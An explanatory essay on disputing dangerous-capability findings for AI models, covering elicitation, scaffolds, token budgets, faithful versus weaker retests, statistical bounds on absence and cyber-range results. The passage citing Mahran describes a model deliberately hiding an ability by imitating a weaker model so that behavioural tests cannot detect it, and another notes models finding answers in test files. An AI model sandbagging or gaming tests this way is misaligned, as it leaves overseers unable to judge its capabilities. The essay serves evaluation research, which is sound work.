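# Contesting findings that an AI capability is present or absent

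## Capability findings, elicitation and retests

AI developers and the public bodies that oversee them test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Each test produces a *capability finding*, a conclusion that the model can or cannot perform a class of tasks at a stated level. Two competent teams sometimes test the same model and reach opposite findings. The side that dislikes a finding will usually want a retest, and what the retest can prove depends heavily on the first finding.

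Suppose a developer tests its new model on 100 hacking exercises, each of which requires breaking into a practice computer and retrieving a hidden string of text. Under the rules, any model that solves 30% or more counts as dangerous. The model solves 12, and the developer reports that it falls below the threshold. The regulator then runs the same exercises on the same model, but gives it better supporting software and lets it work far longer on each problem. This time the model solves 38. If those solutions are genuine, they settle the dispute over whether the model can reach 30%. The developer reported its own test result accurately but wrongly concluded that the model could do no better.

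If the regulator instead tests first and reports 38%, and the developer then repeats the exercises with its own simpler equipment and gets 12%, the earlier finding stands. The model still solved those 38 exercises, even if it solved fewer with worse equipment. The evidence is the same in both cases, 38% with generous equipment and 12% with modest equipment, so the order of the tests shouldn't affect the conclusion. The developer can still argue that some of the solutions were not real, or that the exercises have little to do with real harm, but a low score from a weaker test supports neither argument.

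Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failed test sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the model's best performance. This is a little too strong if it means that failed tests provide no evidence of absence, since a long, well-equipped search that finds nothing is better evidence than a quick one.

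### Capabilities, thresholds and findings

Evaluators infer a model's *capability* at a kind of task from its results on particular tasks of that kind, because they cannot observe the capability directly. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers define precisely what they are measuring before they start. The definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

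A *threshold* is the level of capability at which a rule or company policy begins to treat a model differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies AI companies have written for themselves, counted nine policies with capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Unlike most of the other companies, xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores.

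OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold has no numerical cutoff. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach it by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. A model can also reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Somebody has to judge whether a set of test scores meets either description, so two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about the finding. The 30% line in the story is simpler than most real thresholds and leaves out this judgment.

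A *positive finding* places the model at or above the threshold, and a *negative finding* places it below. Developers sometimes make neither finding. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, though it had not shown that they were present. The positive finding came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". The finding therefore concerns what Astra can do when it is well equipped, and a poor result from a badly equipped Astra would not contradict it.

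Crossing a threshold can lead to extra safeguards, delay or, under some possible rules, a ban. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. For Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were ready. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Crossing the threshold took OpenAI time and money, but the company still released the model on 3 September, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

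Developers of risky models therefore usually want a negative finding, though OpenAI itself made the positive finding about Astra. Regulators have a reason to prefer a positive finding, since they will take much of the blame if they clear a model that later does serious damage. These interests don't show that a particular finding is wrong, but they are reasons to let somebody else check it.

### What goes into a score

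The gap between 12% and 38% in the story comes from *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, give it tools such as a command line, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or set several copies of it to criticise one another's work. Further training on the kind of task being tested can also count as elicitation. Testers who skip this work risk underestimating what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for drawing out hidden abilities, notes that people have found latent capabilities in models long after release.

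On its own, a language model only produces text. To attack a practice computer, it needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the practice machine and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. This continues until the model finds the hidden string or reaches a limit.

Small decisions in the scaffold can affect how far the model gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models with a scaffold that replaced the earlier part of a session with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Without a step like this, a model eventually runs out of room to keep working. Their scaffold also let the model submit up to 999 answers to a task, while many published tests allow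 only one.

The most important limit in the story is the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may process and produce on one task. For one set of short tasks, the AI Security Institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In a simulated network attack it allowed up to 100 million, and thought performance would probably keep improving with more. The institute acknowledged that the small cap, together with a simple scaffold, artificially lowered success rates. But it had a good reason for the cap, because without it the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task each one could handle. So a developer that tests with a modest budget need not be hiding anything. Such a test may be a sensible way to compare this year's model with last year's, but still a poor basis for finding that a capability is absent.

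The last piece is the *transcript*, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did during the test. Transcripts may show whether a model that scored 38% broke into 38 computers or found some of the answers in the test files, which the score alone cannot show. They are just as useful for examining failures, because they may reveal that the model misread the instructions, refused to take part, or was making good progress when its budget ran out. An *evidence audit* checks the transcripts, tasks and scoring to see whether a recorded success was real. It is often what a developer facing a positive finding needs most, and it does not require running the model again.

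The parties may also dispute how much elicitation is fair. A regulator with unlimited money might push a model over the threshold using methods that no plausible attacker could afford, and the developer could reasonably object. Barnett and Thiergart accept this objection where the concern is human misuse, since evaluators then need only consider capabilities that people could actually draw out. They think it does not extend to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found. A rule can deal with the problem by specifying an *elicitation set*, meaning the methods and budgets that count in determining what a model can do.

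Company policies tend to be vague here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, examined one that promised to use prompting, further training and tools to avoid underestimating the company's models. The policy scored only 50% on this criterion because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of the attackers it was worried about. If the rule in the story had fixed an elicitation set in advance, the two sides could have settled whether the regulator's equipment counted before either had a score to defend.

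### Faithful, stronger and weaker retests

People use "rerun" for several different things, and in a dispute the differences decide what the new result is worth.

A *faithful rerun* repeats the original test with the same model, tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring. It can expose a mistake or a lucky result, and it can help either side. If the developer in the story had repeated the regulator's test with the regulator's full setup and got 12% where the regulator got 38%, the regulator would have to explain the difference.

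Faithful retests are hard to run. The International Network's guide warns that different providers may serve models under the same name with materially different capabilities, for instance because one provider has compressed the model to save money. Outputs also vary from run to run, even when the tester sets the model's randomness to zero, so a faithful rerun of a test that gave 12% might well give 10% or 14%. The scoring method has to match as well. If each model gets five attempts at every exercise, a tester who counts an exercise as solved when any attempt succeeds will report a higher figure than one who averages over all the attempts, even from identical transcripts.

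A *stronger retest* uses more or better elicitation than the original test did. The regulator's 38% was a stronger retest when the developer had gone first. A *weaker retest* uses less or worse elicitation. The developer ran a weaker retest when the regulator had gone first, even if the developer called it a rerun. The labels do not depend on who is testing. Outside evaluators are often short of money and computing power, so the developer could easily run the thorough test and the regulator a less thorough retest. If a regulator got 12% after a developer had openly reported 38%, the lower score would not have refuted the developer's finding either.

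A weaker retest is still useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources. In the story, the developer's 12% suggests that an attacker with a simple set-up would get much less out of the model than the regulator did. That could affect how strict the safeguards should be, though the model is above the threshold either way.

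Some retests do not fit either label neatly. One test might have ten times the token budget of another but a much cruder scaffold. More effort does not always raise the score either; McFadyen and colleagues cite research in which longer attempts made performance worse. Elicitation can also inflate a score. If the regulator had repeatedly adjusted its prompts on the same 100 exercises it used for the reported result, 38% might overstate how well the model would do on new ones. The International Network's guide recommends using separate tasks for tuning and for the final score, with perhaps 70% to 80% of them for tuning.

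Nobody can apply the labels without knowing how the original test was set up, and published papers often leave this out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Among those that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the testers had switched that ability on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capabilities, without an account of the elicitation behind it, is a claim about a test configuration. There is also no settled standard for testers to follow. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

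Retesting an AI model differs from reanalysing a sealed physical sample, such as a blood sample split between two laboratories. The sample's contents do not depend on how keen the analyst is to find them, and the first analysis could have erred in either direction, so either side may gain from repeating the same measurement. An AI model's score depends partly on the test procedure, so a right to "a second test" would mean very little unless someone specified which test.

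## Why a retest can overturn a finding of absence more easily than a finding of presence

The regulator in the story needed only one good test to show that the model could reach 30%, but the developer would have had to rule out every testing method that the rule counts to show that the model could not.

Let *m* be the model and *e* an elicitation method, meaning one particular combination of prompts, scaffold, token budget and any further training. Write *p(m, e)* for the model's true success rate under that method, which is the share of exercises it would solve if testers could keep giving it new exercises of the same kind forever. *E* is the elicitation set, the methods that the rule counts, and *t* is the threshold, 30% in the story. Then:

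- The capability is *present* if *p(m, e)* is at least *t* for some method *e* in *E*.
- The capability is *absent* if *p(m, e)* is below *t* for every method *e* in *E*.

A capability is either present or absent in a model, so if the model validly reaches the threshold under even one method in *E*, that proves presence and refutes absence. A failure under one method doesn't settle the question, because another method in *E* may do better.

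The number of successes needed to show that a capability is present depends on the threshold *t*. Under a 30% rule, one solved exercise is not enough. When the question is whether a model can break into a hardened system at all, *t* is barely above zero, so one genuine break-in is enough.

Barnett and Thiergart describe an early case in which the result depended almost entirely on the choice of method. In one team's tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With a new scaffold from another project, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt. The 5% figure was accurate for one method *e*, but it was a very poor guide to how the model would perform with the other methods in *E*.

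Proving absence means showing that the highest *p(m, e)* in the set is below the line, which can take a lot of testing. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a tester wants to know how well a model performs in each of many environments. If the environments are unrelated, the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the number of environments, because results from one carry no information about the others. Looking only for the worst environment takes no fewer trials, since the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is. The same reasoning applies to a tester looking for the best of many unrelated elicitation methods. If one method needs 100 trials, 50 unrelated methods need about 5,000.

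Elicitation methods are usually related, though, and this gives a developer its best way to make a negative finding convincing. Wu and colleagues show that much less testing is needed when the environments overlap enough for one pool of test cases to serve them all. For elicitation, the useful relationship is that some methods are usually better than others. If the model stays far below the threshold with the strongest scaffold in *E* and the largest budget, the developer can reasonably argue that the weaker methods would have done no better. This argument isn't proof, because extra effort occasionally lowers a score.

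### How chance affects each finding

Nobody observes *p(m, e)* directly. Testers see some number of successes in some number of trials, and luck moves that number around.

Suppose a model fails all 100 exercises. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^100. At a true rate of 1%, that chance is 37%, so a model that sometimes succeeds could easily fail all 100. At 2.95%, the chance falls to 5%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore 2.95%, because any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a 95% bound after *n* failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

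Medical researchers use the "rule of three" to approximate the bound as 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect. The guide warns that such a trial does not show that the drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question matters for AI tests, because the 3% bound covers only the method the testers used. A model that fails 100 exercises with a crude scaffold could have any success rate with a better one. A thousand failures with the crude scaffold would lower the bound to 0.3%, but would still not limit the success rate with the better scaffold.

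Chance also doesn't explain the developer's score of 12 out of 100. If the true rate under its method had been 30%, fewer than one in 10,000 such tests would have produced a score of 12 or lower. The developer's negative finding was false even though the developer could be almost certain that the model fell below the threshold with the developer's equipment.

Chance can weaken a positive finding too. The rule in the story counts exercises solved out of a fixed 100, so 38 is enough. If the rule concerned the true success rate on all exercises of that kind, 38 would be weaker evidence. A model with a true rate of exactly 30% would score 38 or more about 5% of the time, so a careful regulator would want more exercises before accepting the finding. Another 200 exercises with the same proportion of successes would make luck a very unlikely explanation. More trials can fix this problem, but they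 cannot show what a strong method would have found if the method used is weak.

Developers can at least get the statistics right for the methods they do use. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, from a workshop at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that such a rate would be hard to believe.

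With 100 trials and the usual 5% error rate, a test supports the claim that a model's true success rate is below a 30% threshold only if the model solves 22 exercises or fewer. A score of 25 is below the threshold but not low enough to support that claim. If the true rate were 25%, the model would score 22 or lower only about 29% of the time, so the test would usually fail to confirm a correct negative finding. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

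Low thresholds make this problem much worse. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and that ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur concludes that for rare but catastrophic behaviour, developers may need evidence other than a larger benchmark.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a dangerous success rate of 30% from a safe rate of 10%. A failure is 90% likely at the safe rate and 70% likely at the dangerous one, so each failure multiplies the evidence for safety by about 1.29. Each success divides it by three. If the tester stops when the evidence favours safety by 19 to 1, twelve failures in a row are enough,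 and each success along the way means four or five more failures are needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent, which could matter a good deal to a developer paying for long agent runs.

The same paper adjusts for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for ten separate dangerous capabilities, and the developer tests each with a 5% risk of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the developer has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. Each test is then allowed a 0.5% error rate, so ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 straight failures instead of 299.

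All these figures assume independent trials, but real exercises often resemble one another. Suppose 100 exercises come in ten groups of ten, each group built from one template, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. The standard correction, which Kaur uses, treats them as equivalent to about 53 independent exercises. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a trial when an expert adapts each one to the model's last answer. An expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one trial, and an independent repeat would require starting again with a different operator or a different random seed.

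When a dispute is about a rate, finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one. Suppose both sides accept the method and disagree only about whether the model produces harmful output 1% or 0.5% of the time. At the higher rate, 520 attempts should produce about five harmful outputs. On Kaur's figures, getting none favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. Getting one also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because one is far fewer than five. A regulator who cited that one output as proof of the higher rate would be misreading the evidence. The advantage of a positive result comes from the word "some" in the definition of presence, and it can disappear when the claim is about how often something happens under a fixed method.

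### Weighing the evidence in odds

Each upper bound describes only one method. Odds help show how much a result should change somebody's mind about the capability itself. Odds of 1:4 on presence mean presence is a quarter as likely as absence, a probability of 20%. A new result multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the capability is present, divided by the chance of seeing it if the capability is absent.

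Suppose a test detects a present capability 40% of the time and gives a false positive 2% of the time, because a recorded success is not always valid. The table compares a positive result on this test with two kinds of failed retest: a weaker retest with the same 40% and 2% rates, and a faithful rerun that should succeed 95% of the time if the original finding was true. All figures are illustrative.

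| Result | Chance if present | Chance if absent | Odds multiply by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test succeeds | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1:4 becomes 5:1 |
| Weaker retest fails | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 9:1 becomes 5.5:1 |
| Faithful rerun fails | 5% | 98% | 0.05 | 9:1 becomes 0.46:1 |

For someone who thought the capability was 20% likely to be present, the positive result raises that estimate to 83%. A failure on the same test would have lowered it only to 13%. The test misses a present capability more often than it finds one, so a failure is likely whether or not the capability is present.

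A person who is 90% confident in an existing positive finding starts at odds of 9:1. A failed weaker retest lowers that confidence to about 85%. A failed faithful rerun lowers it to about 31%, so the person should now think the original finding was probably wrong. Both retests missed the threshold, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each was to succeed if the finding had been true.

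This also explains why the order of the tests doesn't matter, provided that the two results are independent once we know whether the capability is present. Starting from odds of 1:4, a success followed by a failed weaker retest gives odds of about 3:1 (1:4 × 20 × 0.61), and so do the same results in reverse order.

The 95% figure is plausible for the story. If the model's true success rate under the regulator's method were 38%, it would solve at least 30 of 100 fresh exercises about 96% of the time. If the true rate were 31%, the capability would still be present, but the model would solve that many only a little over 60% of the time. A failed faithful rerun is therefore strong evidence against a positive finding well above the threshold, but much weaker evidence against one just above it. Negative findings are also weaker near the threshold, and the AI Security Institute advises that confidence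 in an argument from inability should fall as test results approach it.

In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) apply the same arithmetic to failed retests in psychology. They imagine someone who admires a researcher and gives odds of 50:1 that the researcher's finding is true. One failed replication, with a multiplier of 0.5, lowers the odds to 25:1. Ten failures, with multipliers between 0.5 and 0.8, lower them to 0.54:1. So failed retests can together overturn a positive finding even when no single one does. In the example in the table, five independent failures of the weaker retest would lower the odds from 9:1 to below even.

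Earp and Trafimow add that a failed replication counts for more when the new experiment is closer to the old one. If the experimenters have changed the method, defenders of the original finding can blame the change. But Earp and Trafimow make an exception for changes that improve the measurement. In a dispute over how fast people walked down a corridor, the replicators timed them with laser beams instead of stopwatches, which Earp and Trafimow think made the replication more valid. Similarly, if a stronger retest of an AI includes everything in the original setup and still doesn't find the capability, the developer has at least as good a case against the original finding as it would after a faithful rerun that failed.

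Testers can measure how often a test detects a capability by running it on a model that they know has the capability. Kaur calls this a positive control, and notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Without that number, nobody can tell how strongly a failed test suggests that the capability is absent. A developer who wants a failed retest to count against a regulator's finding could begin by showing that its own test detects the capability in a model known to have it. If the test does so nine times in ten, the regulator would have to explain why the retest failed.

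A failed test can be strong evidence that a model is not dangerous. Kaur gives the example of a skilled testing campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this campaign fails once, the odds of danger are divided by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to have the same effect, if a dangerous model gives a bad result 1 time in 1,000 and an acceptable model half as often. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5, so interpreting a failure requires the tester's success rates against both dangerous and acceptable models.

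How low the odds of danger must be before a regulator clears a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's analysis, somebody who thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should wait until the odds of danger reach 1:100. Starting from even odds, that requires ten independent negative results from the 40% test or two from the 95% test. If releasing a dangerous model is only 10 times as bad, five negative results from the 40% test or one from the 95% test are enough. A developer and a regulator could agree on every test result and both read the evidence correctly, but still disagree about this ratio.

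### Combining two tests

Suppose a developer and a regulator each run one independent test with the 40% detection rate and 2% false positive rate used above. A rule could treat the capability as present if either result is positive, or only if both are.

| Rule | Detects a present capability | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 40% | 2% |
| Either positive counts | 64% | 4% |
| Both must be positive | 16% | 0.04% |

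The "either" rule misses a capability only when both tests miss it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It fits the definition of presence, which requires only one valid success under one method. But more tests also produce more false alarms. With ten independent tests, the rule would detect 99% of present capabilities and wrongly flag 18% of models without the capability. A developer has good reason to object if a regulator can keep testing until a test comes back positive.

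Requiring both results to be positive protects the developer much better, but a negative verdict under this rule is very weak evidence of absence. A present capability produces a negative verdict 84% of the time, so the verdict lowers the odds of presence only slightly, multiplying them by 0.84. A positive verdict would multiply the odds by 400, but a negative one does not show that the model is safe.

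Both rules also discard useful information, because they give every test equal weight. Here, one positive and one negative result together multiply the odds of presence by about 12 (20 × 0.61), even though they look like a tie. When tests differ in strength, it is better to weigh each result by how likely it would be if the capability were present, compared with if it were absent.

The percentages in the table depend on the tests making their mistakes independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, although real test results may be correlated. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe a case where the assumption failed, involving a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice.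 The first round caught nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive in either round should have raised detection from 90% to 99%. But the second round missed the same cancer as the first, so detection stayed at 90%, while false alarms among the 1,299 patients without cancer rose from 129 to 177. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

Shared errors weaken both rules. If two laboratories test a model with the same poor scaffold, they will tend to miss the same abilities, and the "either" rule will detect less than 64%. If they use the same faulty answer key, they will tend to record the same false successes, and requiring both results to be positive will produce false alarms more than 0.04% of the time. A second team helps most when it uses its own scaffold and checks the scoring for itself.

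### What the asymmetry takes for granted

The argument so far relies on valid scoring and an agreed *E*. If the regulator counts a method that the developer thinks is irrelevant, the capability can be present under the regulator's *E* and absent under the developer's. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that testers who stand in for attackers must be at least as capable as those attackers. *E* may also grow as people invent better scaffolds, so a negative finding that was correct last year may need to be re-examined.

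Both sides must also test the same version of the model. If the developer has retrained the model since the regulator's test, neither a failed retest nor a valid success on the new version proves which side was wrong about the earlier one. A failed retest may show only that the retraining worked.

Less obviously, a negative finding assumes that the model was trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes testing in terms of which inputs a model and its evaluator can tell apart. A model that cannot distinguish two inputs has to treat them alike, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. But a model that can draw more distinctions than its evaluator can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would. Mahran proves that no purely behavioural test can detect this imitation if it is exact. The proof concerns the ability to distinguish inputs, which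 a task may require but which does not guarantee success at it. Still, it implies that a developer arguing for absence from test scores alone has to assume that the model was not hiding the ability. A positive finding does not need this assumption, because a model cannot genuinely solve an exercise using an ability it lacks.

Wu and colleagues reach a related limit with a different argument. They show that a model's mistakes can fall within such a small part of a huge set of tasks that no practical number of tests can distinguish the model from a perfect one. The same reasoning applies to a model that fails on everything except a few inputs that nobody has tried. This is a worst case, not evidence that a typical model behaves this way. A developer can add other evidence, such as results from further training meant to draw out hidden abilities, but must then explain why that evidence is good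 enough.

### The claim matters, not the party

The developer's claim in the story is easier to overturn because it is a claim of absence, but developers often claim presence. Suppose a company advertises that its model can repair 60% of a set of software bugs, and a consumer regulator gets 35% with a basic scaffold. The company can answer that customers who use its recommended scaffold will get 60%, and produce the transcripts. To refute the advertisement, the regulator would need a faithful rerun that fails to reach 60%, or an evidence audit showing that some of the repairs were not real.

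Regulators can also be the ones defending a finding of absence. If a public body announces that a model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network, a single researcher with a better scaffold may be able to prove it wrong. Repeating the original test and getting the same low score would not rebut the researcher's result.

Either party can make a negative claim harder to overturn by narrowing it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that AI providers publish their capability results as lower bounds and disclose their test conditions. If the developer in the story had reported only that the model solved 12 exercises with a stated scaffold and token budget, the regulator's result of 38 would not have contradicted the report. But the report would not have shown that the capability was absent, which the developer needed to place the model below the threshold.

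## How much stronger elicitation changes results

Better elicitation often raises a model's score, but this reverses a negative finding only if the new score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 30%, as in the story, a gain of 10 percentage points would reverse a finding based on a score of 25% but not one based on 12%. Researchers have mostly measured gains rather than reversals, so nobody knows what share of negative findings a stronger retest would overturn. The gains do show which findings are close enough to the threshold to be in doubt.

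### A reversal from 2024

GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%, described earlier, came from a rerun of tests that Meta researchers published in April 2024. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, and asked models to exploit the flaws. Most models did not fully solve the tests, and the paper concluded that models could not yet write working exploits on their own without more research.

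Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran two groups of these tests. In the original version, a model received the whole program and had to reply at once with an input that would break it, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason at length, browse the code, use a debugger and run Python scripts. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether it had succeeded.

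The table gives average scores on buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every test.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | New scaffold, 1 try | New scaffold, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
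| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The 5% was Meta's own figure for GPT-4 Turbo. Extra tries with the original prompt raised the model's score to only 0.20, all of it partial credit for inputs that were by chance about the right length. Most of the gain came from the new scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from it, and Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models had trouble chaining several tools together. When they added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72.

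On the second group of tests, which involved more complicated memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, or to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut. Elicitation doesn't explain all of this gain, because the score doubled to 0.32 with the original prompt and a single try when they added a tool that detects crashes more reliably.

The rerun reversed the finding about these tests. It didn't show that the models were useful hackers, and Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers in their daily work.

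Models have since made much of that progress. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the company's evaluations found previously unknown flaws in real software, including two in a program for hosting code. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could begin securing important systems before similar models became widely available. These are newer models, though, so their successes don't show that the 2024 models had the same abilities. A negative finding about GPT-4 Turbo could still be correct, but it would be very weak evidence about what Mythos Preview can do.

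### Larger token budgets in hacking tests

The models in Meta's tests lacked tools and room to reason. More recent testers usually provide both, so any disagreement is more likely to be about the token budget. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published tests of models released before and during November 2025, using private hacking tasks and much larger budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier models had rarely benefited from extra budget because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, while the newer ones could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

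AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the number that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed. Six extra solutions would not raise the developer's 12% in the story to 30%. But if a rule depended on whether a model could carry out a particular attack at all, and that attack was one of the six, a test capped at 10 million tokens would wrongly find the capability absent.

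AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model that scored 12% would need about ten times its original budget to reach 30%, and one that scored 2% would need about 36 times. The example is hypothetical, and real models may gain faster, slower or not at all.

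Such retests can be cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 a run. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's ability.

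AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The paper estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. If a rule set its threshold at an eight-hour task, the smaller budget would produce a negative finding and the larger one a positive finding.

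The gap between results at the two budgets is also growing as models improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would underestimate both what current models can do and how quickly new models are improving.

### Attacks with many steps

Most of those tasks test one skill at a time. Real attackers have to combine many, so AISI also built two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from beginning to end. The first, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company's network. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database. The second requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

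AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain.

The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain, meaning a share of the starting score. For example, a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 percentage points but a relative gain of 25%. A gain of 59 percentage points would mean about 19 extra steps out of 32. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so that gain would have raised its average to about 29, yet the best single run by any model reached only 22. A relative gain of 59% would have raised Opus 4.6's average to between 15 and 16 steps, a large improvement but still well short of completing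 the attack.

Later models completed The Last Ones, but none that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested did so with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, whatever the model's ability. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Those tests used both a larger budget and a better model, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget.

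In the original study, the budget made less difference to the overall result on the industrial range. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third. The developer of such a model could have made a fairly good case that it could not complete that attack, at least with AISI's scaffold.

### Software, mathematics and medicine

Hacking might be unusual because a model often gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside hacking. Their June 2026 paper covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. In the main experiment, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. For the other two benchmarks, they reused AISI's results from its hacking tasks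 and The Last Ones.

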